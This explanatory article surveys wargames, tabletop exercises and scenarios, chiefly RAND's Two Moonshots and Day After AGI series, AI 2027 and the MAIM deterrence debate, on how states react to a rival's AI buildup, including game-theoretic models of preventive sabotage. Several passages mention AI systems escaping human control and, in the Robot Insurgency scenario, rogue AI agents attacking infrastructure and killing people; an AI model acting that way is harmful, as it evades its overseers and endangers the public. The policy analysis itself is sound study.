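# Wargames and Scenarios of Rival Reactions to a Visible AI Buildup

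## What these wargames and scenarios are

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times for its report *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players act as senior US officials, who read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months and must then advise the President. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

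Two Moonshots belongs to a small body of work, most of it published in 2025, in which think tanks, academics and forecasters imagine how a state would respond to seeing another pull ahead in AI. The methods are much older. Armies have long trained officers with wargames, and in the 1960s analysts applied them to nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, pioneered scenario analysis in the same decade, and Royal Dutch Shell made it popular in business after using it to get through the 1973 oil crisis. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, their study of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams playing governments and companies race to build advanced AI.

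### Three formats

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people play opposing sides and their choices change what happens next. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a paper by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues on using language models in wargames, defines it in much the same way. The facilitator decides what each move leads to, or a separate group called the white cell does if the organisers want a neutral party. Wargamers call this adjudication. In a Paris game described at the start of Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the US team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

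A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants take roles and respond to a prepared situation that the organisers reveal in stages. RAND's version takes two hours, needs no preparation and seats ten to sixteen people, according to the *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario in the series (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players get intelligence reports and public information about a crisis in the first turn and an update in the second. In Two Moonshots, everyone plays on the American side, so no player chooses China's moves.

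The two formats are not sharply separated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort games, mainly by length and complexity, into decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale wargames. Decision games last an hour or two, and players answer questions about a prompt, usually without affecting the story. Full-scale wargames can last more than a week and take months or longer to plan. They count Intelligence Rising, which takes four to five hours according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), as a tabletop exercise. By the definition above it is a wargame, because all teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be prudent where resources allow.

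A scenario is a written account of one possible future, with no players. The best known on this subject is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, so one format can inform the other.

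A wargame shows what people choose when their opponent can hit back. A single game follows only one path, and another group might take a different one. Researchers can learn much about why players chose as they did only if the game is designed like an experiment, with one factor varied and enough runs for statistics. Specialists call such games analytic, as in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, to distinguish them from games meant for teaching or exploration. The crisis games behind *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, are an example. The organisers ran them in 2023 as a randomised trial and gave players different knowledge of a rival's AI. Intelligence Rising is closer to a teaching game, since its designers built it primarily to let people experience an AI race.

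Tabletop exercises can produce useful discussion. RAND's organisers hope to learn from them which questions officials try to answer in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had and which plans they find nobody has written. Smith and colleagues argue that gaming suits a problem like AGI because nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they connect. Short sessions also let RAND repeat a scenario with very different groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios when the first report came out, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its page about the "Day After" AGI games. Only some of those concern a rival's buildup, while others deal with rogue AI agents or economic disruption.

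A scenario is a chain of events written by one author or team, in enough detail that a critic can dispute a particular link. The same author or team decides both Washington's moves and Beijing's, so no opposing player challenges their choices. Authors differ over what a scenario is for. In ordinary scenario planning, the future has to be plausible but need not be likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues aim for predictive accuracy and invite readers to check their work in later years, while Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

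Organisers also disagree about what the rival is building. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions of AGI require human-level performance on every intellectual task, whereas others depend on how fast a system could become superhuman. In Intelligence Rising, the most advanced technology is "radically transformative AI", which would affect society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *AI 2027* continues to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A player who hears that China will have AGI in a year may therefore picture a very good office worker or something able to upend the military balance.

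### What a rival can see and what it cannot

An AI buildup is a state's expansion of chips, data centres, power supply and AI-driven industry. Much of it is visible. Data centres are large buildings with heavy power connections, and satellites can photograph them. Listed companies publish what they spend, and in August 2025 Time put combined data-centre spending by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Power demand at the scale these scenarios describe is also hard to hide. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading US company draws 6 gigawatts at peak by the end of 2026, out of 38 gigawatts for AI worldwide. China responds with a single giant site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which receives over 80% of the country's new AI chips.

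Chip purchases are only partly visible, because legal sales leave records at the manufacturer and at customs but smuggled chips do not. In *AI 2027*, China relies on smuggled chips as well as older and domestically made ones.

A government watching from outside sees far less of what those chips are doing. A data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to more compute, meaning the computing power available to train and run AI systems, and the other half to better algorithms, meaning training methods that get more out of the same compute. Satellite pictures don't show better algorithms or unreleased models. The leading company in the story sells one model publicly while it develops a stronger one internally, and it uses the stronger model to speed up its own research, making a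 week and a half's worth of normal algorithmic progress each week.

Counting chips can therefore mislead a rival in either direction. In *AI 2027*, China's best models trail the American ones by only about six months, even though China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute. A state could also look safely behind on every visible measure and then find a better training method.

How much this matters depends on how fast the final stretch goes. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a set of arguments and counterarguments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy about deterring a bid for superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond if capabilities rose over months or years. A sudden jump from a large algorithmic breakthrough might catch China unawares, though such a jump would be surprising given the fairly steady progress of recent years.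 In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers come largely from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. Governments can reduce that ambiguity by investing in better visibility, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI futures and the research questions they raise.

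How players learn of a rival's programme also matters, and accounts of Two Moonshots differ on this. In Girven's short summary, China announces its programme. In the fuller account by Predd and colleagues, the players learn of it from US intelligence. A government that announces a programme wants its rivals to know about it, and may be exaggerating. An intelligence report may be wrong, and acting on it may reveal how the United States obtained it.

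### Four responses

Most reactions that players choose or authors write in response to a known buildup fall into four categories, and a state can pursue several at once. Its choice depends heavily on whether it believes in a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting advantage for whoever reaches a capability first.

Catching up means improving one's own position and leaving the rival's alone. A government is catching up if it reads about a foreign programme and pays for its own data centres, or if it steals the rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Theft counts because the thief can then run the model, while the original owner still has its copy and carries on with its programme.

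Negotiating means seeking terms with the rival, such as a treaty under which both sides cap the size of their largest training runs and admit inspectors. Some written scenarios go further. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures, including "The Corked Bottle", in which the world halts AGI development altogether. According to RAND's newsletter, a large AI malfunction triggers the halt, so the motive is fear of the technology rather than, as in other scenarios, fear of a rival.

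Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a rival's AI programme, mostly by cyberattack. The standard precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant without anyone claiming responsibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and American cyber operations against North Korea's. Sabotage of an AI project might cause a costly training run to produce a disappointing model, leaving the owner unsure whether an enemy or its own engineers were to blame. The threat of sabotage alone might lead governments to avoid provocative projects.

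A strike is an open military attack on data centres, chip factories or power supply, such as destroying a data centre with a missile. The attacker cannot plausibly deny it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list the hostile options in order of escalation: spying, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack and wider war. They think physical attacks on data centres are probably unnecessary. An overt cyberattack, which visibly disrupts the target, falls between sabotage and a strike, and the targeted government might treat it as either.

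A decision point is a moment when a state must choose a response, which may be to wait, and after which some choices are no longer available. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders wonder whether to steal the leading American model now or wait for a better one. They expect the theft to work only once and fear that American security will improve in the meantime.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

People often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably, but the difference is important for AI. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor,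 which had not yet started up, was preventive.

Sabotage or a strike against a rival's AI programme would nearly always be preventive, because the worry is what the rival could do with a model once it is trained. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) uses the term "preventive sabotage" when discussing the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* for states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance.

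Pre-emption is based on warning signs, such as troops massing or aircraft being fuelled, while prevention is based on a forecast of what a rival's programme will produce and when. That forecast depends on the parts of a buildup that outsiders see worst. The distinction may also break down near the end of a race. If a government became convinced that its rival would finish a superintelligence and use it within days to neutralise the government's nuclear weapons, it could regard the last weeks of training as preparation for an attack and call its own action pre-emptive. IAPS doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power before its rivals noticed and intervened, but the frightened government's decision would depend on what it believed.

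### The main works

The works differ most in how much the reacting side knows, and in whether anybody plays that side at all.

| Work | Organiser or authors, year | Runs | Roles | How the rival learns of the buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | None (theory) | No players; rival states in general | Spying on the other side's AI projects |
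| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, "Threat of Sabotage" future | 2025 | None (theory) | No players; rival states in general | Stability requires that each side can see enough of the other's programme |
| Two Moonshots | RAND; Predd and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | Senior US officials; nobody plays China | US intelligence reports |
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, designed from 2018 | 43 between September 2020 and July 2024 | Usually four teams: two governments and two technology companies | Teams see one another's open moves; the facilitator resolves secret ones privately |
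| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025 | None (scenario); about 25 tabletop exercises behind it | No players; US and Chinese governments and two fictional companies | Chinese spies take algorithmic secrets from the leading US company |
| *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* | RAND; Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | None (eight scenarios) | No players; states in general | Concerned with long-run effects on world power |

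## What strategic theory predicts when one state pulls ahead

War destroys things both sides would rather keep, so there should nearly always be some deal that leaves each of two rival governments better off than fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" describes one reason they sometimes fight anyway, called the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise its rival a fair share in future, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. The rival can foresee this and may choose to fight while its odds are still good.

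### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states compete for ten years over a prize worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. The laggard would win a war this year with probability 0.5, but its rival's AI buildup will cut that to 0.2 from next year. War lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.15 whenever it comes, and the winner keeps the prize for the remaining years.

Attacking now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 4.85 to the laggard. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, the leader has no reason to offer more than the laggard could get by fighting, which is 9 × 0.2 − 0.15 = 1.65. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.65, so the laggard attacks.

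This war leaves both sides worse off. If it also lowers the leader's payoff by 0.15, each side gets 4.85 by fighting now and would get 5 from an even split of every year's prize. But a year later the leader could get 9 × 0.8 − 0.15 = 7.05 by fighting and only 4.5 by honouring the split, so the laggard has no reason to believe the leader would honour it.

If an attack this year had only a 0.25 probability of success, fighting would yield 2.35, less than the 2.65 that peace might offer. The laggard would therefore wait, even though its position is about to get worse. The break-even probability of success is 0.28.

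The speed of the decline also matters. If the laggard's chances fall from 0.5 to 0.45 instead of to 0.2, it can get up to 4.90 from peace and has no reason to attack. The leader can make up for a slow decline with immediate concessions, but no single year's concessions are large enough to make up for a sudden one.

Doubling the cost of war to 0.30 does not change whether the laggard fights, because it lowers the value of fighting now and the value of peace by the same amount. Peace loses value because a higher cost of war also weakens the laggard's bargaining threat later. In this example the cost has to reach 4, or 40% of the whole prize, before the laggard with even odds holds back, and the cost of nuclear retaliation would be far higher than that.

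The example treats every attack as an all-out war, but an attack on an AI programme need not be one. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing for Perry World House, points out that some ways of attacking AI targets take very few resources. A state has little reason not to try such an attack, even with a tiny chance of success. So the laggard that wouldn't start a war at 0.25 might still try sabotage.

### Do the laggard's chances really collapse?

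The prediction of an attack depends on the fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and Fearon doubts that AGI would cause such a fall between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that a state can escape its rival's nuclear weapons only by destroying them all in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. A defence that stopped every missile would push the rival towards other ways of delivering its warheads.

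Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it or even coerce it into giving up its weapons programme. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear escalation. A side that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a rival with stronger conventional forces. On this view, AGI could make a country much richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and the fear of being second justifies neither a preventive attack nor an intensive arms race.

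He allows for some exceptions. AGI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. Better missile targeting could also help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan.

Economic and military gains may also arrive slowly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state that builds AGI "would not automatically convert" it into geopolitical dominance. The state would first have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. If this takes years, the lagging state's odds fall gradually, which is when waiting makes sense.

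But a government acts on the odds it believes in, so a leader who wrongly thinks next year's figure is 0.2 will behave as if it were. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is or what it would do. Mistaken expectations may be hard to correct because, according to CNAS, the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe.

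### Is a faster race safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in her Perry World House chapter that a faster race to AGI would be safer, although the theory that sudden shifts cause attacks suggests the opposite. She worries that war could come from the long, ambiguous run-up to AGI, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open race would shorten the run-up. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate how a crisis might unfold, and rivals with roughly the same forecasts would misread each other less.

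Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House collection, thinks speed is the danger. Firms and states in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers got days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage also expects the balance between states to shift within weeks or months, too fast for them to develop the habits that eventually steadied the Cold War. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first. He calls this preemptive war, though by the definitions above, a war to stop a future capability is preventive.

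Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On Brundage's timeline, governments would have almost no time to respond.

The main weakness in Kreps's case is her stated assumption of moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow each other's benchmark results and training scale. She concedes that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up can lose out to one that hides. A fast race without transparency would have the disadvantages of both accounts, because outsiders would know little and the balance would change quickly. Her argument supports openness more strongly than it supports speed.

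### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Besides attacking or waiting, the laggard could try to catch up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that choice as a simple game in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose once, at the same time and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the game, exactly one of them will build AGI, and both have the same information and the same view of the stakes.

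The country that reaches the technology first receives A, and the other receives B, its benefit from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as losing control of an AI system or war between great powers.

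The table works this through with illustrative numbers: A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side, which equals 2 here, is what a country expects to gain by racing against a cautious rival, before subtracting c.

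When c is 3, racing against a cautious rival yields 5 instead of 6, so racing is no longer always the best choice. It is still the best reply to a rival who races, yielding 3 rather than 1, because the danger exists once one country races and the other gains nothing by staying slow. Both countries holding back and both racing are now stable outcomes. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and conclude that, besides agreeing on the danger, each side needs a way to verify that the other is holding back.

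This implies that a briefing about catastrophic risk will stop players in the exercises from racing only if they also have reason to trust what the other side is doing.

Real governments can revise their choice every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, both hold back only when the interim return from the baseline pace exceeds the interim return from accelerating alone by a large enough margin. This margin grows as AGI looks closer, which makes restraint harder. With the numbers above and c = 1, it is about 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%.

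Countries can also threaten to race permanently if another country cheats. That threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint leaves countries better off in the meantime than mutual racing, but only if each country can detect cheating.

The assumption most open to doubt is that both countries see the stakes alike. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let America win the race, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A country that expects to be a good follower has a B close to its A. If B is 8 instead of 2, the gain from racing in the table falls from 2 to 0.5, and accelerating stops being dominant even when c is only 1. Such a country would also have a strong interest in spying but little reason to sabotage research it planned to copy.

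### Sabotage as the equilibrium

In that model a country can speed up but cannot slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, 2026) adds the option of sabotage and begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the dominant outcome both sides adopt a policy of sabotage.

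Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and decisive "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that escapes control. Those conditions support joint action against proliferation.

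In both RAND papers, shared danger makes cooperation possible. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can encourage restraint, as game theorists would usually expect, while Root finds that it makes matters worse. One reason may be that his players can damage each other during the game. The results also depend on payoffs the authors chose, and nobody has measured how much either government values an AGI lead.

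### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect sabotage, and they try to use that expectation as a basis for stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

One theory is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The theory predicts that other states will therefore disable the project before it gets that far, and that a leader who understands this will not attempt it.

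IAPS separates a descriptive claim from a recommendation here. The descriptive claim is that Beijing would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it and would act to stop the project, and that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is to try to bring about a world in which the United States and China advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Someone can accept that China would be tempted to sabotage an American project and still think it unwise to base policy on that temptation.

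The commitment problem explains why the laggard might attack, but it gives no reason to think the leader will back down. The leader could instead hide the project or hurry to finish it. RAND's Two Moonshots can't test how the leader would respond, because nobody in it plays the leader.

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates several objections that Rehman and colleagues, fellow critics at RAND, raised in an earlier commentary. There is no obvious threshold at which to attack, because superintelligence is likely to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival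 acted might be able to block the attack. Mazarr fears that each side would scrutinise the other with near paranoia, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence.

Other critics reach similar conclusions. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests the idea against standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that the current proposal doesn't meet them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the nuclear parallel, because an unusually successful training run is harder to recognize than a missile launch.

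Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics by returning to the descriptive claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone recommends them, but that the right stabilising measures could make them less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues had already proposed agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They also said they most want to prevent AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, which is the closest thing to a red line in their earlier paper.

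This answers some objections better than others. The number of targets is a strong objection to a campaign of missile strikes but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which might need to spoil only one training run. The objections about threshold and intelligence are harder to answer. Research is automated gradually and on a company's own servers, so a rival could easily miss it or believe it was happening where it wasn't.

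### Riding out the transition

Mazarr offers an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would invest in intelligence about the other and avoid falling far behind. The central element is resilience, which includes dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and preparing society for AI-driven cyberattacks or pathogens. He argues that nuclear peace held during the Cold War because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to make one.

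*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to this for the United States. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as they appear, so that it can avoid disaster whichever way the race goes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

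Each half of Rideout affects one number in the worked example. When the United States is ahead, a more resilient AI industry lowers China's chance of success if it attacks now. If that chance fell to 0.25, China would wait. When the United States is behind, good countermeasures keep its future odds from falling to 0.2, so it has less reason to attack China. Neither effect depends on knowing exactly when a rival will reach AGI, which is an advantage over MAIM.

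Resilience is expensive, though. Mueller notes in his Perry World House chapter that a country pays for most defences up front, and that an attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. He considers other approaches, but threats of retaliation are hard to make credible against an attacker nobody can identify, and promises or shared technology require some trust between the two governments. A well-protected leading state might also worry its rival more, because the rival would lose its last means of stopping a bid for dominance.

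In addition to resilience, CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out when and how it would try to block a Chinese AGI project. It also wants Washington to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

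## Simulated White House meetings on a Chinese push for AGI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting in which officials who have learned of a foreign AI programme advise the President. Unlike the states in the formal models, these officials do not know their country's chances or payoffs. They have some intelligence reports, which they interpret differently. RAND's analysts study what the participants argue about.

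RAND analysts ran "Day After" exercises on other threats before they turned to AGI. They began with nuclear proliferation and later ran one on attacks against information networks for RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the later exercise, senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary crisis that included a regional military confrontation. The AGI series came out of an initiative that, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND launched in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI appears. RAND runs the AGI exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential.

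### How the meetings run

Each exercise imitates the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, whose cabinet-level officials debate security questions without the President present and advise the President on them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format most fully. Each player takes a post on the committee, and the facilitator chairs. RAND wants only light role play, in which players speak for their department's interests but needn't imitate its current head.

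An expert opens the first of the two turns by briefing the players on the crisis and answering their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, which options from the players' fictional staffs would help, and what could go wrong. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps with new information. They finish by reviewing the advice they gave in the first turn. Some groups also consider what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

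The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND tells players to assume that politics, foreign relations and the weak points in American infrastructure are the same as today, apart from any changes the scenario mentions, so AI has advanced a lot while little else has changed.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. The published reports are the analysts' interpretation of these conversations, so they are useful for learning why officials disagreed but much less useful for estimating how many would choose a given option. That suits RAND's purpose, because Smith and colleagues think the US government will probably make its AGI policy in response to crises and want to prepare officials for them.

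Girven had counted 52 runs by October 2025, averaging about 27 player hours each, or 13 to 14 people for two hours. RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in the same format with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

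The mix of players varies a good deal between runs. Smith and colleagues list 50 players across four runs of their scenario, 17 of them current or former US officials. Eleven of those 17 were in a single run, where everybody had worked in government. Another run had one official and nine junior analysts. An "official" response in this series may therefore come mostly from researchers playing officials.

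Girven mentioned Cyber Surprise among the scenarios RAND would report on next. RAND's first report covered the Two Moonshots scenario, which deals directly with China's pursuit of AGI.

### Two Moonshots, turn by turn

The players learn from the first turn's intelligence reports that China has decided on a $200 billion programme with a 12-month deadline, but they learn nothing about what Chinese laboratories can do today.

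The budget would not by itself put China ahead, because American technology companies were already investing on that scale in 2025. The deadline is more worrying. It could mean that Chinese researchers have found a method that makes AGI achievable in a year. It could also be a political target that the engineers privately consider impossible, in which case China will have many new data centres after 12 months but no AGI. The intelligence report is consistent with both explanations, which call for different American responses.

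In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that its system has crossed a performance threshold, which the company says amounts to AGI. It asks for direct government support.

The players now have to judge a second technical claim, this one from an American company with its own interests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in the six runs felt they had to decide whether to believe both the claim implied by China's timeline and the one the company made openly. The company's claim should be easier to check because the government could ask to test the system, but it would need people able to design and run a test at short notice. Participants wanted the government to build the capacity to understand frontier AI at home as well as abroad.

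They also wanted a framework for how the government deals with AI companies. Without one, the Principals Committee would have to work out the terms of support during the crisis, including what the government would get in return. Supporting the company could also lead Beijing, if it found out, to conclude that American officials had examined the claim and believed it.

### What the players recommended

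Much of the discussion was about what was holding American companies back. Participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw a chance to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

All of these measures would speed up American development without interfering with China's programme. Officials may favour them partly because they can recommend them without settling the argument about China's deadline, since more electricity and capital would help American industry even if the Chinese programme failed. But a new power station or transmission line usually takes years, so relaxing the rules would do little for a race that ends in 12 months. Opening government data to companies could happen faster, but it would put state secrets on company servers and give foreign spies even more reason to attack them.

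Other participants looked outwards. Some recommended action to counter China's AI progress, and some wanted to seek an entente, meaning an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance. Predd and colleagues connect these recommendations to what each participant believed:

| What the participant believed | What the participant was inclined to recommend |
|---|---|
| Falling behind China is a worse danger than AI's threat to humanity | Counter China's AI progress or accelerate America's |
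| AI's safety risks are very serious | Give up some of the lead over China in order to reach an entente |
| Whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage | Respond more aggressively, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures |

Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage also gave more thought to options that would help American AI but weaken stability between the United States and China. This includes both strategic stability, where neither country sees a benefit in attacking first, and crisis stability, where a confrontation doesn't itself push either side to attack. The belief plays the same role here as the sudden fall in the laggard's odds does in the theory of preventive war.

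The phrase "counter China's AI progress" could cover both tighter limits on chip sales and a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. The six runs are evidence that some Americans in this position would consider destabilising steps, but Predd and colleagues mention neither sabotage nor strikes in their main findings, so the runs don't establish how far those people would go.

The other big disagreement was over how much time participants had, and their estimates depended on what they took AGI to be. Someone who pictures a capable digital worker may think the government has years, while someone who pictures a system that quickly improves itself may think it has weeks. Two committee members could therefore agree with everything in a briefing and still disagree completely about how urgent it was. The National Security Advisor could avoid some of that confusion by asking the company what its threshold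 measures.

Cutting short normal procedures to act quickly is risky. Interagency review is slow partly because it gives people time to challenge the intelligence and point out side effects. The participants who were surest that AGI would bring a lasting advantage were also the ones whose plans would remove those checks, so fewer people would be able to notice if the Chinese deadline was a bluff or a mistake.

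### How much the beliefs explain

The links in the table are plausible, but the exercise can't establish that the beliefs caused the recommendations, because participants brought their beliefs with them. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China might have said that AGI brings a lasting advantage because that was the best argument available for it. RAND's analysts couldn't have told from what participants said whether the belief or the recommendation came first.

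RAND could separate the two by giving groups different briefings. One group might hear that a country with AGI would keep its lead for a decade, and another that rivals would catch up in three months. If the first group recommended harsher measures across many runs, the belief in a lasting lead would be partly responsible. The 2023 CSIS games similarly randomized what players knew about a rival's AI.

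A participant can also have both of the main concerns, fear of China and fear of the technology. Someone who thinks that whoever reaches AGI first will have a permanent advantage, and that a rushed AGI could kill everybody, has reason both to race and to seek an entente. An entente would be especially hard to trust if the advantage were permanent, because a country that cheated and won would never face the consequences. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told Time that he considered the darker view of AI risk "a distinct possibility" but saw no contradiction between safety and vigorous efforts to win the race.

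### When the attacker is unknown

The Robot Insurgency scenario is about rogue AI agents, but one of its findings concerns how officials would treat China when they don't know whether China has attacked them.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits American vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. The players don't learn who is responsible. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, and in every run the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

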